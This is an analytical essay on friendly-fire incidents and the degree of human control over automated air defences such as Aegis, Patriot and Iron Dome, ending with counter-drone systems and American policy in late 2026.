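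Rogers was under real time pressure, but of a different kind from that on a Phalanx crew. He had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat, roughly 15 to 24 times as long as destroyer captains later had against Houthi ballistic missiles. A person could have checked the aircraft's height in that time. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, though his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats. Some of the pressure on Rogers came from earlier human choices. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, America's most senior officer at the time of the shooting, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

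### The Gettysburg and the F/A-18

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second one. The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group it was protecting, of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, and of cohesion across the group. The investigation also describes a good deal of faulty equipment, which the summary doesn't mention.

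The threat that night was real. Jets from the carrier Harry S. Truman had struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Around the time of the incident, the carrier's strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Several Super Hornets were flying back to the carrier, including one that had been refuelling the others.

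Two systems that should have marked them as friendly were unreliable. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours earlier that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the cruiser's IFF had been breaking down for weeks, sometimes leaving outdated responses on the screen. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

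Poor preparation and communication made these faults more dangerous. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the strike. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre as the jets came back, and that nobody had told it the IFF was malfunctioning. Some of the crew thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A missing IFF reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and it is no evidence at all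 when the IFF is broken.

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025), because the information available to him, taken as a whole, pointed against it. They also faulted sailors up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping doubts to themselves and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Such overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reverse happened on the Vincennes, where the machine's figures were right.

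The two aviators in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at the other jet, and the missile passed within one or two plane lengths of its tail. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, missing a chance to stop further shots while the second missile was in the air.

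Sources disagree about how much the equipment was to blame. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems inconsistent with the failures it goes on to list. The investigators included the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, but held that the captain could have understood the faults and allowed for them. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and limited proficiency.

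## The Patriot missile system and its friendly-fire deaths in 2003

The captain of each Aegis cruiser ordered the shot. The US Army's Patriot, a land-based defence against aircraft and missiles, is a harder case because crews can run it in a mode that lets the computer fire unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three people in them. In a third incident, an American pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet.

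### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The software sorts radar tracks into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile and anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. According to Bode and Watts, the software bases the category on how the object is flying, where the track started, and whether the object is obeying the airspace rules for friendly aircraft. The operators see the category as a symbol on their screens. The software also ranks the threats and picks a launcher.

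According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Patriot in semi-automatic mode holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Patriot is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised weapon in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies that high, and hesitating could have meant losing a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley mainly objects that its automatic mode is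 nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. An Aegis crew, by contrast, can set one rule for sea-skimming missiles and another for everything else.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this policy in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for operators to manage each engagement themselves. Hawley writes that the Army was so pleased with the results that it came to rely on automatic mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The results may not have justified this confidence. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the true figure below 9 per cent.

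### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing its two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched a missile.

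The software had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Bode and Watts point out that with tighter criteria, the system may fail to recognize a real missile that flies slightly slower than expected or arrives from an unexpected angle.

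The board concluded that an answer in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF equipment before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. A Mode 1 query would have helped only if the Tornado's equipment could still answer it.

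The crew also knew very little about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. When the board called the battery "autonomous", it was referring to this isolation, not to the computer firing by itself. The published summary does not give the firing mode. Hawley implies that it was automatic, but the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, so the best evidence is that a person decided to fire.

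The crew had a minute to think, but almost no information except the symbol. The board believed that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. Bode and Watts, citing Scharre's *Army of None*, add that the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

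The American inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes because they let a crew fire at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

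### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, a day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, another Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, told Fox News and other outlets. Nobody was hurt. An American official explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery (Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003)).

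Much less is public about this case than about the two shootdowns. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. The official statements do not cover how the software had classified the F-16, whether anyone had queried its IFF, or how many seconds remained. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If true, this would be the war's clearest example of a Patriot selecting a friendly aircraft with nobody watching, but no official account confirms it.

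The pilot made an identification error too, believing the radar belonged to the enemy. He had some reason to be nervous. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, describes allied aircrews dropping chaff, manoeuvring hard and calling radar planes for help to break Patriot batteries' lock on them.

### The F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that Patriot missiles were one of his main worries, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April, he was flying his F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot shot him down near Karbala.

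CENTCOM took 20 months to publish a summary of its inquiry. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the summary's findings. One battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front reached the same conclusion and judged that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made people at the other sites more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. CENTCOM did not explain how everyone had mistaken the jet for a missile.

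Hawley's account differs. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing and people had a chance to take a second look. On 2 April the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, wanted to prepare for a shot and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report, cites a line from the official inquiry that supports Hawley. It says the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is not quite the same as ordering it to shoot.

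Hawley also believes that there was no ballistic missile and that the radar was not tracking the Hornet. In his account, electromagnetic interference created a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile with its own radar seeker, and when it reached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, the seeker detected White's jet instead. If he is right, nobody on the ground classified the Hornet at all, and an IFF query to the false track could not have saved White. According to CENTCOM, the batteries detected the jet itself. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct.

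According to Hawley, a human order released the weapon, but the person who gave it did not know he was giving permission to fire. An Army board thought he still should have aborted the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crew had done what the Army taught them. CENTCOM told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

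The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

The board blamed friendly fire on both equipment and operating habits. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. The networks that should have let Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar planes share tracks were inadequate, so a battery could be "very much alone". Crews also ran the largely automatic system, and trusted its software, in a way that suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days they engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights,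 which the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

That ratio matters because false alarms depend on how many harmless objects there are to misclassify. Suppose that the software recognises every real missile but wrongly classifies one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. It is then right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights, which sounds excellent. But 41,000 flights would produce 41 false alarms, against nine real ones, so 82 per cent of the targets would be friendly. In general, the share of alarms that are false is

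false alarms ÷ (false alarms + real missiles detected).

The table applies this to several error rates. The last row works backwards from the two aircraft that Patriots shot down.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
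| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

Patriot therefore shot down only about one in 20,500 friendly flights, but two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The true rate of misclassification was probably higher, since crews did not fire at every false track. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries and saw their screens show incoming ballistic missiles where there were only friendly aircraft, or sometimes nothing at all.

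Rare errors are also difficult to find in testing. The board noted that with about 60 fire units watching, the opportunities for a mistake ran into the millions. No test range can fly enough friendly aircraft past a battery to reveal an error that happens once in a million observations.

The same software's alarms are more reliable during a heavy attack. If 100 missiles arrive while 20 friendly aircraft are in the air, even an error rate of one in 100 produces an average of 0.2 false alarms, so more than 99 per cent of alarms are correct. Automatic mode is easier to justify then, especially as operators have less time to decide. The crews in 2003 were using a mode designed for heavy attacks while many friendly aircraft were overhead.

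A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it fails for different reasons from the first. At the rate of one in 1,000, an IFF query that cleared 99 per cent of the misclassified aircraft would reduce the 41 false alarms to fewer than one. The confirmations in White's case were not independent in this way. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software, and a command centre relying on their reports, can all make the same mistake, so agreement among the three may be little stronger evidence than a single report.

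### Why the operators did not object

An operator is supposed to be an independent check too. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the answer, thinks the job itself is at fault. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to act. Their attention drifts, and because the computer does the routine work, they lose track of what is going on. When something odd happens, they have to catch up before they can judge whether to intervene, and they may not have enough time.

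Training could have helped, but after 1991 the Army gave operators less of it and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley attributes this to a common belief that more automated systems need less skilled operators. He thinks they need more skilled ones, because the operator has to understand the software well enough to notice when it is wrong. Instead, crews practised set drills until they could perform them correctly. Hawley calls both these crews and Patriot's software "brittle" because they cope badly with unfamiliar situations.

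Hawley names over-reliance on the machine as a major contributor to the shootdowns. This is automation bias, in which a person acts on a wrong output without checking it or fails to notice a problem because the machine has not flagged it. People who are neither lazy nor stupid can do this, because checking a computer that has always been right seems to waste seconds that could matter. Drills can strengthen the habit. When nearly every missile symbol in training represents a missile, operators learn to accept the symbol without question, but in Iraq it was much more likely to be wrong.

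It is less clear how far automation bias explains the loss of the Tornado, because the crew had no contrary evidence to ignore. They had no reply from the aircraft, no Mode 1 codes and a poor link to headquarters. They could still have doubted the symbol for long enough to see whether the track changed. In White's case, Hawley's account points to confusion about the firing mode at least as much as to misplaced trust.

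Switching to semi-automatic mode would not have removed the bias. An operator who trusts the symbol on the screen will approve the shot, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He had warned the Army of these problems in a paper he drafted in 1992, and a specialist on the 2003 inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral source on his own predictions, but the British board and the Defense Science Board separately criticised how crews were taught to trust the machine.

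### Changes after 2003

The most immediate change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against them. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

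The Army also added more checks before a launch and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003, including how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system can be wrong. But training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they were proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

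The British board's reviewing officer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground station after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of any IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 fixed and safe corridors set aside for returning aircraft. The American armed forces have since replaced Mode 4 with a newer version, Mode 5, but identification equipment can still fail, as the Gettysburg's did.

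The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control over Patriot. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the system, but warns against distrusting the automation so much that they hold it back during a saturation attack. A crew would have to recognise which situation it was in and change modes to suit, which takes more expertise than leaving the system in one mode.

Patriot's supporters can point to its record against missiles. CENTCOM told Arms Control Today in 2003 that Patriots had destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and had not fired at six others because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Defense Science Board noted that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Patriot crews faced a larger attack on 23 June 2025, when Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base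 in Qatar. President Trump said that the defenders had shot down 13, and the Pentagon later acknowledged that one had hit the base. Qatar had closed its airspace beforehand, so the crews had far fewer friendly aircraft to worry about than in 2003. Their success is therefore only weak evidence that Patriot can tell missiles from friendly jets, though it is good evidence that Patriot can stop missiles.

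### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a piloted fighter rather than a ground-based missile battery, probably shot down the jets.

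The Wall Street Journal's sources also suspected a single Kuwaiti pilot. Investigators were examining whether the F-15s' identification equipment had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*. By September, the Congressional Research Service had listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*). No official statement has blamed automation, although a commentary in New Lines Magazine treated the incident as a warning about AI. If a pilot fired, the comparison with Patriot is poor.

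On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz. Rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition, and CENTCOM began investigating whether friendly fire brought down the jet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* and Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). The announcement does not establish who fired, if anyone did, or whether a person or a computer chose the target.

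## Defences against rockets and drones arriving in large numbers

Ship guns and tank protection systems fire by themselves because nobody can approve a shot in the few seconds available. Saturation attacks give armed forces a second reason to remove human approval, even against slow targets, because an operator may have time to decide about any one incoming weapon but not all of them.

### Twenty drones and one operator

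Suppose a radar detects 20 attack drones at once, 5 kilometres from a power station. They fly at 50 metres a second, roughly the speed of the Shahed drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, so they will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to examine each drone and approve a shot will have time for only 10 of them, and the other 10 will reach the power station.

The number of drones that operators can clear is roughly

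operators × (detection range ÷ drone speed) ÷ seconds per approval,

which here is 1 × (5,000 ÷ 50) ÷ 10 = 10. The defenders cannot slow the drones down, but they can change everything else in the formula. They can also let the operator approve several drones at a time.

| Arrangement | Time before the drones arrive | Drones cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, 10 seconds per drone | 100 s | 10 |
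| Two operators who divide the drones between them | 100 s | 20 |
| One operator, with a radar that sees 10 km | 200 s | 20 |
| One operator, 5 seconds per drone | 100 s | 20 |
| One operator who approves groups of five, 20 seconds per group | 100 s | 20, in 80 s |
| No approval | 100 s | 20, if the weapons can keep up |

Full automation is therefore one remedy among several. Two operators, the longer-range radar and group approval would together clear 100 drones.

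The alternatives have drawbacks. Two operators may pick the same drone unless the software divides the drones between them. Small drones reflect little radar energy, and hills and buildings can hide them, so detecting them 10 kilometres away may be hard. A person who approves an attack on a group also approves attacking any friendly drone in it. Still, the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows a person to select a "specific target group", so group approval can keep a person involved in choosing targets.

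The table's last row depends on the defenders' weapons. If the power station has a single gun that takes 10 seconds to destroy each drone, the operator can approve the next target while the gun fires at the current one. Even if all the drones were in range from the start, the gun would destroy nine with operator approval and 10 without it. Automatic firing makes a large difference only when the defenders can launch many interceptors at once.

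To overwhelm an operator, an attacker also has to make the drones arrive together. If the same 20 drones fly in a line 500 metres apart, a new one comes into view every 10 seconds, and one operator can keep up with them.

Rockets leave much less room for these remedies. An operator who has 15 seconds and needs 10 to approve each interception can approve only one. *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that militants in Gaza fired as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021.

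### How Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land

Israel's main defence against such attacks is Iron Dome, which made its first interception in April 2011. According to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a battery has a radar, a battle management computer and three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles. It can defend up to 150 square kilometres.

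Most of the rockets are unguided, which makes their landing place predictable. Once the motor burns out, only gravity and the air affect the rocket's path. The radar measures its position several times, and the computer works out its speed and extends the curve to the ground. Leaving out air resistance, the remaining flight time *t* and the distance *x* still to travel over the ground are

t = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) ÷ g  and  x = w × t,

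where *h* is the rocket's height, *u* its upward speed, *w* its horizontal speed and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A rocket 500 metres up, climbing at 200 metres a second and moving forward at the same rate, will land in about 43 seconds and 8.6 kilometres away. If the radar has underestimated both speeds by 1 per cent, the true landing point is about 160 metres further on, which can be the difference between a field and a street. Further measurements shrink the error, but the crew has less time left to act on them.

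If a rocket is heading for open ground, the software advises the crew not to fire. This saves an interceptor that costs about $50,000 and leaves the crew with fewer shots to consider when many rockets arrive at once.

People make part of the decision to launch an interceptor in advance, when they mark the areas to protect. The computer can then predict whether a rocket will land in one of them. In 2017 Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said that in a large war with Hezbollah his forces could not protect everything and would give crowded cities priority over emptier areas.

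The software then plans how to intercept the remaining rockets. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* says it calculates more than 800 possible solutions for each target within a few seconds. It matches rockets with interceptors and launchers, keeps to no-fire zones, and tries to limit the danger to friendly aircraft and to people below. It then proposes the best complete plan, including the choice of target, and prompts the operator to authorise the launch. The operator can approve the plan, pick another from the list, or override the system and assign a particular launcher.

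### How much the crew decides

Other accounts give the crew a much smaller role. Raviv (2018), in *How Israel’s Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be*, writes that the designers had the automated system decide entirely by itself because short-range rockets and mortars from Gaza would leave less than 15 seconds for the decision. Five soldiers would monitor the system from a trailer but would have no time to push a "Fire!" button. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don’t need a human to pull the trigger*, likewise reports that Iron Dome needs no human intervention, although its crew can switch to manual operation.

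An officer who used the system contradicts this. In February 2017 Lieutenant Dima Kisilov was on duty near Eilat when four rockets came from the Sinai peninsula. He told Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* that Iron Dome has no "auto-pilot" and that the crew makes the decision. Its radar also picks up birds and clouds, and even when the system correctly identifies a rocket, the officer has to judge whether it threatens Israelis or is part of the fighting inside Sinai. Kisilov checked with a technician who was seeing slightly different data, then decided to intercept, all in 14 seconds.

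Kisilov's account is the best evidence that crews have really made the decision, because he made it himself. He also describes group approval, with one decision covering a barrage of four rockets, at an average of 3.5 seconds per rocket. But he was telling a newspaper about his proudest moment, which gave him some reason to play down the computer's part.

The accounts are compatible if Iron Dome, like Patriot, has more than one firing mode. Hall's mention of manual operation suggests that it does, and Raviv is writing about the shortest-range attacks, where approval is hardest. Defense Update's description and Kisilov's experience would then fit the mode in which a person approves the launch. This explanation is an inference, and none of these accounts gives the settings that batteries near Gaza use. Iron Dome is therefore not proof either that machines already make launch decisions alone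 or that people can always keep up.

### Launches at gunfire and friendly aircraft

On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire. Hamas was holding an exercise in Gaza, and the software classified the bullets as rockets heading for the Israeli community of Zikim. Gross reports about 20 interceptors in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, while Ahronheim (2018) reports 10 in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*. The launches set off sirens and sent thousands of people to shelters. Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions. Gross suggests the army may have done so because it mistakenly believed Hamas had aimed the gunfire at Israel.

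Haimovich denied any human or technical error. He said his forces had "five seconds to decide" and chose not to take a chance, according to Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. The army had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border. In November 2015, a battery had similarly fired one interceptor at gunfire inside Gaza after upgrades made it highly sensitive, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015).

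Haimovich's "we" does not make clear whether a person approved the 2018 launches. If someone did, their five seconds of judgement added little, because the track on the screen looked like a rocket's. The more important decision came earlier, when people lowered the threshold for calling something a rocket. That was a defensible choice in a quiet week, when interceptors were plentiful and a missed rocket could kill a family. Haimovich said he would intercept things in routine times that he would let through in an emergency.

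The same readiness to fire is more dangerous when friendly aircraft are overhead. In May 2021 Iron Dome shot down one of Israel's own Skylark drones, and the army confirmed it, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). The crew mistook the drone for a hostile aircraft, according to a Haaretz report cited by Defense Industry Daily. In the same conflict, an Iron Dome battery fired at an Israeli F-15 fighter. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reports that the crew on the ground noticed the mistake seconds before impact and ordered the interceptor to destroy itself. The pilots learned of it only when they landed and found shrapnel damage.

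The F-15 case is good evidence for keeping somebody at the console, even when that person cannot approve every shot. The F-15 survived because somebody was still checking the target after launch, in a conflict in which militants fired 4,070 rockets in 10 days, according to the army's count reported in Janes. The Patriot missile that killed Nathan White in 2003 could also have been aborted in flight, but nobody sent the command.

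Automation does not help defenders who run out of interceptors. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired several thousand rockets while Israel had fewer than a thousand interceptors ready in the field, according to the American manufacturer Raytheon, a partner in Iron Dome, quoted in AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*. Raytheon has a commercial interest in the comparison because it now proposes lasers and microwave weapons for such attacks. But any interceptor battery can run out, since one with four full launchers has 80 interceptors however quickly it makes decisions.

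### Gun turrets and interceptor drones

Defenders want cheap ammunition to use against cheap drones. They have therefore returned to guns, now aimed by computer, and created a market for small drones that ram other drones.

The simplest of these weapons is a rifle sight, the SMASH 2000L, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter. A soldier points the rifle at a drone, locks the sight onto it and holds the trigger, and the computer fires when it calculates that the bullet will hit. The soldier chooses the target, so the rifle is semi-autonomous at most. US Air Force personnel fired it in a qualification exercise in Wyoming in May 2026, according to a photo caption in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026).

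Gun turrets can automate more of the engagement sequence. The Bullfrog, made by the Texan company Allen Control Systems, is a machine gun on a motorised mount, with cameras and software that find a drone, track it and aim. US forces have tried it in demonstrations in which an operator approved the shots. The company says the gun could also fire without that approval, but the demonstrations show only that the software can aim well enough to hit small drones.

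Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret may be more autonomous. Its developers said in 2025 that it finds, tracks and fires at drones with almost no human help once a crew has set it up, and that a prototype had shot down four Shaheds. They made these claims while raising money to build more turrets. Four kills would show that the gun works, but not how often a person intervened or what else the software might have fired at.

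Interceptor drones can have autonomy in steering to a target or in choosing one, and people often confuse the two. The Sting, made by the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, is a fast drone that a pilot steers by video towards a target others have found on radar. Developers have been adding terminal guidance to such drones, so that the pilot marks the target on the screen and image recognition steers the drone for the last stretch. The drone then locks on by itself, but it still attacks the object that a person picked. Letting it search an area and choose its own target would be a much bigger step.

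Ukraine has used Merops, an American system, and US soldiers have introduced it to NATO forces in Poland and Romania. It combines remote control with onboard homing, so it may still hit its target when the radio link is jammed. The US Army's older Coyote interceptor also homes in by itself, after soldiers have found the drone with a ground radar and launched the interceptor at it. Both have hit drones in combat, but that does not show that either selects its own targets. Video of a successful interception cannot show this either, because a hit looks the same whether a pilot or a computer steered the last hundred metres.

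Some American caution about automatic firing has come from a misunderstanding of policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that no such rule existed, and that the policy even exempted such defences from its special senior review. Human approval of each engagement was therefore a choice that commanders could change without changing the policy.

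### Why drones weaken the older case for automatic defence

The older argument for automatic defence was that incoming missiles were very fast and unlike anything else in the sky. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 74 seconds to cover the last 3.7 kilometres to a ship, which gives a person time to look at it through a camera. Speed therefore gives little reason to fire on drones automatically, and the argument has to depend on how many arrive at once.

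Low speed also makes a drone harder to distinguish from light aircraft, many of which cruise at about 50 metres a second, and a small drone that hovers or circles can resemble a bird on radar. Unlike a rocket, a drone has no fixed landing point, because it has an engine and can turn. Iron Dome's most useful reason for not firing is a prediction that the rocket will land on empty ground, but a drone heading for an empty field could still turn towards a target.

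Friendly drones are even harder to identify, because they may be the same model as hostile ones. Small drones often carry no equivalent of an aircraft's IFF equipment. Over a city, defenders may need to know whether a drone's operator has permission to fly, which radar cannot show. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* describes American training that teaches police officers to tell authorised drones from hostile ones. Where hobbyists, farmers and news crews fly drones, harmless ones may greatly outnumber hostile ones, which creates the same false-alarm problem that Patriot had in 2003.

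Stopping a correctly identified drone can still endanger other people. A heavy machine gun bullet that misses can travel more than six kilometres. A drone that is hit still falls, perhaps with its explosives intact, and debris also falls after Iron Dome interceptions, according to DW. Jamming uses no bullets but can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. Defenders can often ignore these dangers over open sea, but in a town somebody has to weigh them against the harm the drone would do if it got through. The drone's speed and course provide little of the information needed for that judgement.

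Automatic firing is easier to justify in some places than others. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in February 2022, so something that looks like a large drone heading for a power station at night is unlikely to be a private aeroplane, though it could be one of Ukraine's own military drones. Automatic firing is harder to justify at an American base near a commercial airport, where there are few attacks and a lot of harmless air traffic.

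### American counter-drone policy in late 2026

American bases have nonetheless reported a surge of unauthorised drones, some of them apparently flying in coordinated swarms. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced about 10 older policy memos with one that gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and C-UAS stands for counter-unmanned aircraft systems.)

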